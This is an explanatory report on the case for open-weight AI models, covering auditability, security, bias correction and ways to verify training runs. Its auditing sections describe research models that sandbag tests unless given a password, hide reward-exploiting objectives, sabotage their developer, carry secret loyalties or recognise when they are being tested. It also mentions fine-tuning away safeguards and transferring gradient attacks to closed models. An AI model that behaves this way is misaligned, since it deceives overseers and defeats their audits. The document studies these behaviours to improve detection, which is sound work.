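# Open-source AI models: the arguments from security, auditability and bias correction, and the evidence for each

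## What open release means and what is claimed for it

Open-source AI models are models that anyone can download, run on their own machines and change. Some developers publish nearly everything that went into a model, but most publish only the finished model. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI keep their leading models on their own servers or those of approved hosts, and sell access.

Supporters of open release say that it lowers costs and lets users choose their supplier freely. They also say that outsiders can audit an open model, that many reviewers make it more secure, that varied contributors and data make it less biased, and that people can find and fix the biases that remain. These claims matter to policy because American officials have argued for years over whether to restrict open models, and the argument intensified again in July 2026.

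### Weights, training data and training code

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input, such as a question, into an output. Meta's Muse Spark Open has 816 billion weights yet runs on two desktop computers, according to the industry newsletter *Edition 15* (Patience, 2026). The developer sets the weights by running a program that feeds the model an enormous number of examples and adjusts them a little at a time, so that the outputs come closer to what the developer wants.

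The training data is the set of examples the model learns from. Training starts with a huge body of general text and later uses smaller sets of worked answers and records of which of two answers people preferred. The training code is the set of programs that filter the data, run the training and test the result. Someone who has the weights has the finished model and can use it indefinitely without knowing what data or code produced it.

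A developer can therefore release one of the three and withhold the others. In *Can Open Be Too Open?*, a review of the security literature, Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026) sort current models by which parts are public and find that most models in common use fall into three groups. The table follows their sorting and adds two models from Meta and some newer open-weight models that Hedlin (2026) names in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*.

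| Level of release | What the developer publishes | Examples in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | None of the three; outsiders use the model through an interface | Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini, OpenAI's flagship GPT models, Meta's Muse Wonder |
| Open-weight | The weights, often with little about the data | Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, GLM 5.3, Qwen3.8, Meta's Muse Spark Open |
| Fully open | The weights, all or most of the training data, and the training code | OLMo (Allen Institute for AI), Apertus 1.5 (Switzerland), Nvidia's Nemotron 3 |

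A few models fall in between. ALIA, a Spanish model, comes with its weights and code but not its data, while Zyphra publishes the weights and data for Zamba2 but not the code. Even models called "fully open" can leave out some data. Nvidia withholds the part of Nemotron 3's data that it has no right to redistribute. Some developers publish a list of web addresses instead of the data, which is weaker because the pages can change or disappear.

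*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that people often call a model "open source" when its developer has released only the weights. The paper comes from Concordia AI, a safety and governance organisation, and Z.AI, the Chinese company that makes the GLM models. This loose usage confuses the debate, because a supporter can cite benefits that require the data and code while defending a release that includes neither.

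### Access and alteration

Someone with black-box access to a model can only send it inputs and see its outputs. Someone with white-box access can also read and change its weights and observe its internal activity as it runs. Anyone who downloads a model's weights has white-box access, while customers of a closed model normally have only black-box access.

Developers can, however, give outsiders some access to a model without releasing it openly. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US government's telecommunications agency, describes arrangements in which a developer gives the weights only to vetted researchers. Some closed developers also let customers adjust a model through the interface. So a good argument for letting auditors see inside a model does not by itself justify letting everyone download it.

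Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data to change its behaviour, for instance on text in a language that was rare in the original data. It costs far less than training a model from scratch. Other changes need no new data. Quantisation stores each weight less precisely so that the model fits on a smaller machine, pruning deletes some of the weights, and merging combines several models into one. The result of any of these methods is a derivative model, which its maker can also publish.

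The same techniques work on safeguards, the measures meant to stop a model from helping with harm. A user with the weights can fine-tune away the safeguards that the developer trained into the model and leave off those placed around it. As Tse and colleagues point out, a company can open a closed model whenever it likes, but it can never close an open one. NTIA gives the example of Mixtral 8x7B, which the French company Mistral AI released over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system designed so that no single party controls it.

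### Who makes the claims

The most prominent recent statement of the case for openness is Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter to American policymakers dated 24 July 2026. Microsoft led the effort, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). Twenty-five companies and groups signed at launch, including Nvidia, Meta, IBM, Hugging Face (the main website for sharing models) and the Linux Foundation. Constantin's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* (2026) reported that day that the most conspicuous absences were OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) soon put the number of signatories at 32, including OpenAI. By 3 August there were more than 270, and Microsoft's list included Google but not Anthropic.

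The letter was a response to reports that US officials might ban American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Such a ban would matter because most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. Hedlin also cites a July estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the leading open-weight models are only four to seven months behind the best closed ones at cyber tasks.

Much of the letter concerns competition, cost and control over one's own data, and the signatories make no claim about bias. On safety, they write that closed models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect", whereas open weights let a broad community "examine their behavior, identify vulnerabilities, develop safeguards, and improve them over time". They base this on a comparison with open-source software, which they say showed that "transparency can be more secure than obscurity". They also admit "real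 and distinct risks", namely that the developer loses control of the weights on release and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

President Biden ordered a study of open-weight models in an executive order of October 2023, and NTIA published its report in July 2024, drawing on 332 public comments. The report considered only models with at least tens of billions of weights that could pose serious risks to security or public safety. NTIA did not find enough evidence to justify restricting open weights or to rule out restrictions in the future, so it recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act.

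NTIA also counted only marginal benefits and risks, a rule worth keeping. Among other things, this meant that open weights had to produce more of a benefit or risk than closed models do. Under that rule, a researcher who uncovers a flaw by chatting with a model through its website has shown the value of outside testing but not of releasing weights, because she could have done the same with a closed model.

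### The claims as chains of steps

The claim that openness makes models safer is hard to test as it stands. Listing the steps that must happen between the release and the benefit makes it easier to test, because a failure at any step prevents the benefit.

The argument from auditability has four steps: a developer releases a model, outsiders inspect it, they find something wrong, and the public learns of it. Strictly, in a third-party audit someone independent of the developer tests the model against stated criteria, though much of the inspection supporters have in mind is more casual. NTIA wrote that open weights "more readily allow neutral third-party entities to assess systems, perform audits" and check what developers say about their own safety tests. It expected developers to use the findings in their next models, and members of the public to prepare better for failures they had heard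 about. Tse and colleagues expect outsiders to find "bugs, biases, and discrepancies between developer claims and actual behavior".

Unlike the July letter, NTIA cautioned that weights alone are not enough for the more exhaustive kinds of testing. It also said they are necessary for most useful testing. The audit argument relies heavily on this second claim, which is a strong one given how much people learn about closed models by questioning them. If black-box testing finds most of what matters, the first step of the chain adds little.

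The security chain is longer. A developer releases a model, many people review it, some of them discover a flaw, someone repairs it, and users adopt the repair. Zingg and colleagues trace the idea to the "Many-Eyes Principle" of open-source software, which holds that with enough independent reviewers every bug becomes easy to find. The July letter covers the steps up to teams fixing the vulnerabilities they have discovered, but does not discuss whether users adopt the fixes.

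With a closed model, that last step is mostly automatic. The company puts the repaired model behind the same interface, and every customer then uses it, whether they know it or not. Someone who has downloaded a model has to hear about the repair, then download and install the new version. If they run a derivative, they may have to wait for its maker to repeat the repair. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that a fix works only where downstream developers choose to adopt it and that nothing guarantees they will, even though one of the two organisations behind their framework releases open weights itself.

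The letter contains another security argument, which is easily confused with the first. The signatories say that attackers now use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability to detect and simulate attacks. This argument is about using a model to protect other systems, such as a hospital's or a bank's network, not about whether the model itself is secure. A model with many flaws could still be very good at finding vulnerabilities in other software.

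Bias here means a systematic difference in how a model treats or describes groups of people, or a systematic slant on contested issues. Openness might reduce it in two ways, and supporters do not always say which they mean.

On the first route, release attracts varied contributors, who bring varied data that make the model less biased. NTIA called it essential to include "diverse communities and participants" in work against bias, but did not explain how their participation would change a model. The mechanism depends on how much the developer releases. If a developer publishes only the weights, the model has already been trained, and newcomers can add data only by fine-tuning. To change the original data mixture, contributors need either a developer who accepts their data before training starts or a fully open release and enough computing power to build their own model from it.

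In the second route, researchers measure bias in a released model and correct it, and users then adopt the corrected version. NTIA wrote that "a wider community of researchers can work to identify biases in models" and can then address them. It matters less here who those researchers are, but they need a measure of bias that enough people accept for a change in the score to count as an improvement. The route then faces the same obstacle as the security chain, which is that somebody has to install the corrected model.

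NTIA warned that open weights could also make bias worse. The access needed to correct a model also allows someone to undo the correction, and the agency said users could fine-tune away a developer's guardrails against biased output or build the model into decisions about people's rights with little oversight. It listed the ability to test for bias among the benefits of open weights and discriminatory outcomes among the risks, and said more research was needed to tell whether open models substantially change the risk of discrimination.

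### The reply: test before release

On 27 July 2026, three days after the letter, Anthropic published a response by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Some people had accused the company of wanting to ban open weights to protect its business, and Amodei answered that it had never advocated a ban. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and agreed with the signatories that open weights widen access, give customers more control and, at least for some uses, strengthen competition.

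He disagreed with them on safety, rejecting the ideas that open weights "necessarily make it easier to develop safeguards" and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely. His example was biology, where a sufficiently capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while a defence would take years even if all went well. He also thought open models may carry more risk than closed ones, because guardrails are very difficult to apply to them, their use is hard to monitor, and nobody can withdraw them. He therefore wants mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks (the last being the risk that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend) before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He argues that whether openness adds risk, and whether developers can mitigate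 it, should "emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance".

Amodei is responding to a slightly stronger claim than the one in the letter Microsoft published. The signatories wrote only that openness "may be" one of the most important paths to safety, and they also call for rigorous evaluation. They differ from Amodei on when evidence about a model's harms is needed. The signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", which in practice means that many models will be released before anyone knows whether they are harmful. Amodei wants to know before release, because a release can't be undone.

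Both sides have a financial interest in the outcome. The signatories include chip makers and cloud companies that sell the computing that open models run on. Patience argues that free models limit what the closed laboratories can charge, and Constantin judged that those laboratories would gain most from a crackdown. Amodei concedes that a ban would shield American AI companies from competition, but says that this has never been his goal.

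His proposal suits the question of danger better than the claims about audits, repair and bias. Before release, a laboratory can measure how much a model would help an attacker, but the only evidence on whether outsiders will inspect the model, or whether the people running it will install a fix, comes from models already released.

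## What outsiders can test when they have the weights

NTIA thought that most useful testing of a model requires its weights. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case for that view. Its argument starts from the number of possible inputs, which is far too large for anyone to try them all. An auditor who can only send questions has to guess which ones matter, so her results depend on her guesses. She can prove that a failure exists by triggering it, but she can't rule out further failures, however many good answers she gets.

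*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) trained models to secretly favour one beneficiary, but only under a certain condition. Even when auditors knew the condition, five standard black-box techniques failed to detect the loyalty unless the auditors also knew whom the model favoured.

Black-box tests show how a model behaves in practice only if it behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. The usual defence of these tests is that they observe the behaviour people care about. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and counts the results' faithfulness to real behaviour as an advantage. However, in the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so dangerous abilities could go undetected.

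### What each kind of access adds

The simplest benefit of having the weights is that the auditor's copy stays the same. Someone who audits a closed model through its interface has to trust that the developer is serving the model it advertises and will not change it later. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks because AI systems change so often. With a downloaded model, the auditor can compute a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does, and publish it with her findings. Anyone can then check whether they are running the model she tested. Zingg and colleagues point out that customers of a closed model can only look for signs of a swap in its outputs.

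With a fixed copy, the developer also cannot patch only the answers an auditor has complained about and leave the underlying fault in place. But the copy does not include any filters that a company runs around the model, so an audit of the weights alone can make the finished service look worse than it is.

Access to exact probabilities answers a different question: how likely is a bad answer that has never appeared? A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token it knows, and the software picks one. Ordinary users see only the pick. Someone running the model can see the probabilities and multiply them to get the exact chance of a whole answer:

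P(answer | question) = P(token 1 | question) × P(token 2 | question, token 1) × …

If a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of giving a particular dangerous reply, an auditor who can only sample answers needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If she can see the probabilities the model assigns to each token, she can calculate that chance in one pass. However, she needs the reply's exact wording to do this, and a dangerous reply can be worded in countless ways. She also may not need the weights, since a developer can choose to show probabilities through an interface. Casper and colleagues call such partial access "grey-box" access.

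Auditors can use gradients to search for inputs that make a model fail, instead of trying inputs blindly. A gradient measures how much a small change in each number going into a calculation would change the result, so an auditor can use it to move step by step towards such an input. This works best on images, because pixels, unlike words, can change by tiny amounts. For text, researchers use approximations, or use the gradient to choose which words to try swapping. The resulting prompts often look like gibberish, and Casper and colleagues argue that human testers would be very unlikely to come up with them. They concede that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive, including some written by hand.

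Casper and colleagues report that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from running a gradient search on an open model and then trying the result on the closed models. Open weights can therefore give both auditors and attackers of closed models some of the benefit of white-box access.

Researchers read a model's internal activity to try to find information that its output leaves out. As a model processes a prompt, each layer produces numbers called activations. A probe is a simple classifier trained to recognise something specific in those numbers, such as deception. A sparse autoencoder breaks the activations down into many features, which people or other models then try to label.

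Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter its users' politics. Black-box tests can only collect examples of its answers. With the weights, testers can also check whether a classifier can tell from the model's activations if a user has said she is conservative or liberal. If it cannot, that is much stronger evidence that the model does not adjust its answers to her politics. But a capable model will almost certainly register what she said, because it needs to follow the conversation, and finding that information in the activations does not show that it affects the answers.

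Fine-tuning can help to show whether a model lacks an ability or is deliberately underperforming in tests, which researchers call sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models, two of which performed badly on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. A second team spent 160 person-hours on transcripts, prompts and probes to find the sandbagging models, but classified only one of the five correctly. The probes correctly pointed to sandbagging in one model but also raised false alarms, because the first team had given the models odd habits such as overusing double negatives.

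In a further 80 person-hours, the second team was also allowed to train the models, and it got two of the five right. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the sandbagging models' full performance. But it sometimes improved the other models too, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. This matters less to an auditor who only wants to know how dangerous a model could be, because she can use the higher score whatever caused it. She needs that score for an open-weight model anyway, because anyone who downloads the model can fine-tune it.

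In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) instead test how easily a model learns a behaviour. They fine-tune it on blatant examples but let only a small, random share of its parameters (the numbers adjusted in training) change, usually between 3% and 25%. A model that already has the behaviour somewhere tends to pick it up even under this limit, while other models have difficulty. Their score divides the strength of the behaviour after this limited training by its strength after full training. With 5% of parameters free to change, Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored 0.64 for falsely claiming to have run code, and 0.00 for both lashing out in anger and recommending hard drugs.

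Nobody had planted the false claims about code, which makes this more realistic than most tests of auditing tools. But other researchers had already found them with a large search over prompts, so the new method confirmed a known fault. Kane and colleagues did not compare it with other methods in a realistic audit. The auditor must still guess the behaviour, though no longer the prompt that triggers it. Kane and colleagues add that companies that already sell fine-tuning through an interface could adapt it to allow this test without releasing any weights.

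### The hidden-objective game

The best-known experiment on white-box auditing is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic. Reward models are programs that score a language model's answers during training. The researchers gave a language model 52 false beliefs about what these programs score highly and trained it to exploit those beliefs. One belief, according to *Diff Mining* (2026), was that recipes score higher if they include chocolate, even where it is completely inappropriate. They then trained the model to hide all this.

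Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three found the hidden objective, a result *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) also reports. Those three had the weights and the training data. The fourth team could only query the model and did not find the objective.

The result supports white-box access less strongly than it appears to, because the successful teams had both the weights and the training data, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two. Searching the training data for odd material might have been enough. Someone with only the weights has less access than the successful teams had, but more than the unsuccessful ones.

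Anthropic's later paper *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* narrows the gap a little. It tested AI agents on the same game, giving them chat, interpretability tools and a tool for searching the training data. A single agent solved it 13% of the time, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. The paper found that interpretability and the data search were both key to winning. The researchers had also used this game to develop the agents, so the success rates may overstate the agents' ability.

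Two other methods do not need the training data. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a known behaviour into each of hundreds of copies of a model, then trained a small add-on that makes the copies describe their own behaviour. When they attached the add-on to an open replica of the game's model, the replica reported 16 of the 52 behaviours across 100 questions, compared with 2 without the add-on. It never reported trying to please reward models.

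The *Diff Mining* method compares the raw scores behind the token probabilities before and after fine-tuning. On a model with the same planted beliefs, the tokens most associated with the change included "chocolate", "Kotlin" (a programming language, the subject of another false belief) and "AI". An auditor could learn a lot from those clues, but she would need the earlier version of the model, which developers do not always publish.

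### AuditBench

Because one model is a small sample, Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 from Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 70B. They chose 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations and subtly favouring Russia's interests. They trained models to show each behaviour in two ways, using either example conversations or documents describing the behaviour, and then used two methods to train the models not to confess it.

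The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It could always chat with the target, and in most runs it had one extra tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. The researchers ran each combination of model and tool 16 times. The table gives some of the overall success rates.

| What the agent had | Type of tool | Success rate |
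|---|---|---|
| Chat plus automated text completion | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Chat plus automated sampling of the user's side | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Chat plus automated prefilling | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Chat alone | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Chat plus summaries from Petri, an automated tester | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Chat plus a push towards honesty in the activations | White-box | 22.3% |

In the three best tools, a second AI model writes many varied prompts and the agent reads the results. Text completion gives the target raw text to continue, with no chat format. Sampling the user's side makes the target write what a user might say next, and prefilling forces its answer to begin with chosen words. Without the second model's help, the agent did no better with these techniques than with chat alone.

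White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest targets, the models trained on documents and less thoroughly trained against confessing. They made little difference on the corresponding models trained on conversations. On models trained more thoroughly against confessing, they lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on average. A tool can lower the success rate by distracting the agent. For example, when the researchers pushed a model's activations towards honesty, the model often confessed to faults it did not have, and the agent investigated them.

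With one model, which was sceptical of AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs by chatting and in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, whose features pointed it towards AI policy. But it succeeded in 15 with each of two of the automated black-box tools. No white-box tool helped with a model that gave Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback. Having that model write the user's messages did help, because it started inventing users who said they worked at Anthropic.

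The most successful tools in AuditBench are black-box in that they only read the model's outputs, but they need control over the raw text that goes into it. Anyone running their own copy has that control, while customers of a closed model have it only if the developer allows it. AuditBench therefore does not show that outsiders can do just as well without the weights. Part of the value of having the weights may be that outsiders can prompt the model more freely, even if they do not understand its internals.

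White-box tools have also improved since. The agent succeeded 59% of the time with Shenoy and colleagues' add-on, against 44% with the best earlier white-box tool. Shenoy and colleagues report 53% for the best black-box tool, while Sheshadri and colleagues report 58%, so the add-on's lead over black-box tools is between one and six points. In *WaXup*, Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026) tested a refinement of the same general approach. The refinement averages the weights of existing copies to create extra training examples, and it raised the rate at which AuditBench models described their hidden behaviour by 4.7 points.

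All these models have planted faults, and Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow fine-tuning may leave clearer traces than ordinary training. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) adds that nobody knows whether a tool's gains on planted behaviours carry over to natural ones. A more capable agent might also make better use of the white-box tools' output.

Black-box methods can work very well on a model that hasn't been trained to conceal its behavior. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (January 2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues tested a light version of Anthropic's own audit on five models, three of which they had trained to sabotage the company. An automated tester produced about 2,100 conversations per model, and a human researcher sorted all five models correctly within two hours without tools that read activations. The automated tester's own summaries and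 average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. None of the models had been trained to conceal what they were doing, so the result is weak evidence about the harder cases in AuditBench.

### Why reading weights is unlike reading code

Someone who opens a file of model weights finds nothing she can read. Supporters of open release often compare it with publishing source code, but code, unlike weights, is written for people to understand, and a reviewer can usually work out what a suspicious line does. No single number in the weights means "flatter the user", and Zingg and colleagues note that the weights have no clear semantic link to the model's behaviour. No known method reliably translates them into a list of what the model will do.

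Interpretability tools recover some of this meaning, but so far they mostly provide leads. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested in *Pando* how much these leads help when an auditor cannot get the answer by asking the model. They trained 720 small models, each to follow a hidden rule when making yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car given its price, age and colour. Some models explained their true rule, some explained nothing, and some confidently described a false rule. An AI auditor saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with output from one interpretability tool, and had to predict its other decisions.

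Where the explanations were true, prompting for them matched or beat every white-box tool. Where they were missing or false, gradient methods improved accuracy by three to five percentage points, and the other white-box methods, including sparse autoencoders, gave no reliable benefit. The researchers think that most tools mainly picked up what was in the input, such as the car's colour, whether or not the model used it to decide. The example of the user's politics has the same weakness.

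Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what any internal reading can add:

0 ≤ Acc\*(D, V, W) − Acc\*(D, V) ≤ √(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X))

D is the set of decisions the auditor has seen, V is the model's explanation, and W is the tool's reading. Acc\* is the best accuracy achievable with the information in brackets, X is a new input, and Y is the model's decision on it. I is how much the reading reveals about Y beyond what the auditor already knows. However much of the model she can see, the gain is zero if the reading reveals nothing new. White-box access is therefore most valuable when the model's outputs are uninformative or misleading, which is also when she has the least to check her readings against.

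The add-ons that make models describe themselves work best on changes made to a known starting model. When Shenoy and colleagues planted two behaviours in the starting model before training the add-on, the models described those behaviours in only 8–10% of responses, down from 22–26%. The method is therefore better suited to checking a derivative of a familiar model than to auditing the original.

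### Giving auditors the same access privately

Closed developers can reply that auditors need access to the weights but the public does not. Casper and colleagues largely agree. They support white-box audits but do not call for open release. Instead, they propose interfaces through which auditors could run gradient searches, read activations and fine-tune a model on the developer's own servers. They think this would allow every white-box technique they list except copying the weights. For more flexible work, auditors could visit a secure room at the company, much as international inspectors visit nuclear sites. They admit that designing a suitable interface is still an open problem, partly because some readings could let an auditor reconstruct the weights.

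A private audit could go deeper than an audit of an open-weight model because it could cover material that doesn't come with public weights. Casper and colleagues want auditors to see the training data, code and internal test results, and Brundage and colleagues add governance records and interviews with staff. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for such audits. They regard the lowest as the best of current practice and say the top two are not yet feasible.

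Private access depends on the developer's consent. Casper and colleagues wrote in 2024 that, as far as the public knew, every outside audit of a leading closed model had been black-box, and they thought developers had strong incentives to keep it that way. Brundage and colleagues say that companies that do share private information usually do so under one-off contracts, and can strongly influence when an audit happens, what it covers and what the auditor publishes. Researchers who have downloaded a model don't need permission to examine it, and anyone who doubts their findings can repeat the work on the same weights.

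Open weights also help private auditors indirectly, because researchers developed and tested many of these tools on open models. The AuditBench and sandbagging models were versions of Llama, and Zhong and colleagues used Google's Gemma. An auditor invited into a closed laboratory would bring methods that outsiders had been able to test for weaknesses on models like these. That benefit requires some capable open models, but it doesn't require every new model to be open.

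## Whether released weights can be checked against their training data and code

Published training data helps an auditor only if the developer trained the model on it. Someone who downloads a fully open model gets the weights, data and code from the same developer, and has to trust that the data and code produced the weights. The developer could, by mistake or on purpose, leave documents out of the published data or publish code from a slightly different run.

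Open-source software has a good answer to this kind of doubt, called a reproducible build. A compiler turns source code into a file that a computer can run. Most users download only the finished file, so they can't tell whether it came from the code that reviewers read. In a reproducible build, the same source code always produces exactly the same file, so anyone can rebuild the program and compare the two files bit by bit. Zingg and colleagues think this also discourages cheating, because a developer who ships a doctored file knows how easily someone could catch it. Users no longer need the developer's word about where the file came from, though they still have to trust the compiler and any outside code in the program.

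### Why retraining gives a different model

The same check for a language model would mean retraining it from the published data and code, then comparing the weights. Very few organisations could afford this. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang) cites estimates of $60 million to $120 million for a training run like that of Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest open-weight model of 2024.

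Even with the money, the weights would almost certainly not match. Computers keep only a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits:

(100 + 0.4) + 0.4 → 100 + 0.4 → 100

100 + (0.4 + 0.4) → 100 + 0.8 → 101

On the first line, rounding removes each 0.4 when it is added. On the second, the two small numbers together are large enough to survive rounding. Real chips keep more digits, so the differences are much smaller, but training involves an enormous number of sums. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) explain in *OPEN-1B* that a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip developers use for training, may split one sum across thousands of parallel lanes and combine the results in a pattern that depends on the hardware. Each training step starts from the weights the last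 one produced, so a difference in a final digit affects every later step.

Because of the cost and this randomness, Zingg and colleagues conclude that outsiders have no practical way to confirm that published data and code produced a model's weights. Users of fully open models must therefore trust the developer, and trust that nobody has planted anything harmful in the data, which is far too large to read. They are still better off than customers of a closed model, since they can read the code, search the data and retrain small parts of the model as a rough check. But a regulator who inspects all three parts of a fully open release could approve data and code that the developer never used.

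### Proving the training run mathematically

Jia and colleagues proposed an early remedy, proof-of-learning, in 2021. The developer saves the weights at intervals during training and records which data it used between saves. A checker picks some of these intervals, repeats the training for only those, and tests whether the resulting weights are close to the next saved ones. This takes far less computation than repeating the whole run.

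Because of rounding, the checker has to accept weights that don't match exactly, and a dishonest developer can exploit that margin. Fang and colleagues analysed such attacks in *Proof-of-Learning Is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2023). Donaghy and colleagues add that a few pieces of data are enough to plant a hidden behaviour, so a method that gives only probable answers could miss it.

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a computation gave a certain result without revealing its private inputs. In principle, a developer could use one to prove that a particular dataset produced a model while keeping the dataset secret, and anyone could check the proof quickly on a laptop. But producing the proof is slow. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier system called Kaizen needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, an image-recognition network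 that is tiny by today's standards. At that rate, proving a run of 80,000 steps would take more than two years.

Fine-tuning is easier to prove when it changes only a small part of a model. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reduced the proving time to about 17 seconds per step this way. Proving that a large model was trained from scratch is still impractical, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate that existing methods would add about 500,000 times the cost of the training. They also point out that these methods replace the GPU's rounded arithmetic with exact whole-number arithmetic. The proof therefore covers a slightly different computation from the one the developer ran.

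Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think a different design could avoid both problems. The developer would publish fingerprints of its intermediate results during training, and independent devices would record the traffic between its machines. An auditor would then demand proofs for a random sample of steps. They estimate that this would add roughly 2–10% to the developer's training costs and that a working prototype is about three years away. They also list 13 problems still to solve. The design covers only models that use all their weights for every token, which excludes DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2.

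Liang and colleagues reduce the computation needed by proving a model's test score instead of its training. The developer first commits to a fixed set of weights, and the auditor then picks some test text. The developer proves how well the model scores on that text without revealing the weights. For a model with 13 billion weights, proving the main operations took 131 seconds. This could stop a developer that keeps its weights private from tuning its model to a test it has already seen, but it provides no evidence about the training data. It also adds little for an open-weight model, because anyone can download the weights and run the test.

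### Training on secure hardware

Some chips contain a trusted execution environment, a sealed area that even the machine's operator cannot read or change. When a program starts there, the chip computes a fingerprint of the program and signs it with a key the manufacturer has certified. In attested training, the program also records fingerprints of the data it reads and the weights it produces. Someone with the published data, code and weights can compute the same fingerprints and compare them with the signed record. Zingg and colleagues describe this as moving trust from the developer to the chip maker.

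Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL*M*, built such a system from an Intel processor and an Nvidia H100 GPU. Their main problem was that training data is often too big for the sealed area, so the program has to fetch records from an ordinary disk in random order. The program fingerprints each record as it arrives and combines the fingerprints so that their order doesn't affect the result. If a developer swaps a record on the disk, the final fingerprint changes. When they trained a model, this record-keeping added at most 5.6% to the training time on the same secure hardware.

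That model was GPT-2, with only 124 million weights, and the largest they fine-tuned had 8 billion. They also did not analyze physical attacks on the hardware, a serious gap when the developer under suspicion may own the machine.

Running in secure mode slows training because the chips must encrypt everything they send each other. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025) found that training on four GPUs took 8.68 times as long on average. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found a slowdown of only 10–13% on one machine with eight newer GPUs. The two tests used different models and software, so better chips may not explain the whole improvement. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a confidential computing company. They did not test whether the hardware is secure or measure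 training across several machines, which the largest models need.

Older GPUs have no secure mode. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) says that without a secure GPU, training a large model entirely inside a secure processor is often impractical. It proposes having an ordinary GPU do the heavy computation while the secure processor recomputes a random sample of it.

Zingg and colleagues argue that attested training gives the public a full guarantee only for fully open models, since users need the data, code and weights to check the fingerprints. A closed developer could still use attested training to satisfy a regulator. Chantasantitam and colleagues designed their system to prove particular facts about a model or its data, such as how a dataset breaks down by some attribute, without revealing either.

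### OPEN-1B: making the repeat run match

In verifiable training, someone else repeats the training under conditions that make an honest repeat produce the same weights. In one version, an auditor retrains the whole model, and both she and the developer save fingerprints of the weights during training. If their final weights differ, they compare fingerprints from halfway through, then from halfway through the part that contains the disagreement, and continue until they find the first step where the fingerprints differ. This works, but the auditor needs nearly as much computing power as the developer.

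Donaghy and colleagues built OPEN-1B so that many auditors could share the auditing. They work at Gensyn, which is creating a market where anyone can sell computing time. According to Gensyn's *Verde*, that market needs a way to check computations done by untrusted suppliers. The company therefore has a commercial interest in showing that the method works.

The team first had to make different kinds of chip produce identical results, down to the last bit. Most training software has a "deterministic" mode that gives the same result every time on the same machine, but the result may differ on another kind of chip. Gensyn wrote a library called RepOps that adds numbers in the same order on every chip. It also standardizes smaller details, such as whether a chip rounds once or twice when it multiplies two numbers and adds a third. Random numbers come from a formula based on the seed and the position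 in the sequence, so every chip gets the same ones. The training documents also stay in the same order, however many GPUs share the work.

OPEN-1B has 1.61 billion weights. Gensyn trained it on 400 billion tokens in 80,957 steps, using 48 H100 GPUs for nearly 28 days. Gensyn published the data, the code, a fingerprint for every step and a full copy of the model every 100 steps. It also released a program that lets an auditor repeat any step on her own machine, with an Nvidia GPU, an Apple chip or only an ordinary processor. The program does the work of each of the 48 GPUs in turn, adds up the results in the original order and updates the weights. The auditor then checks whether the resulting fingerprint matches the published one. Several auditors can confirm the whole run by dividing the steps among themselves and confirming every one.

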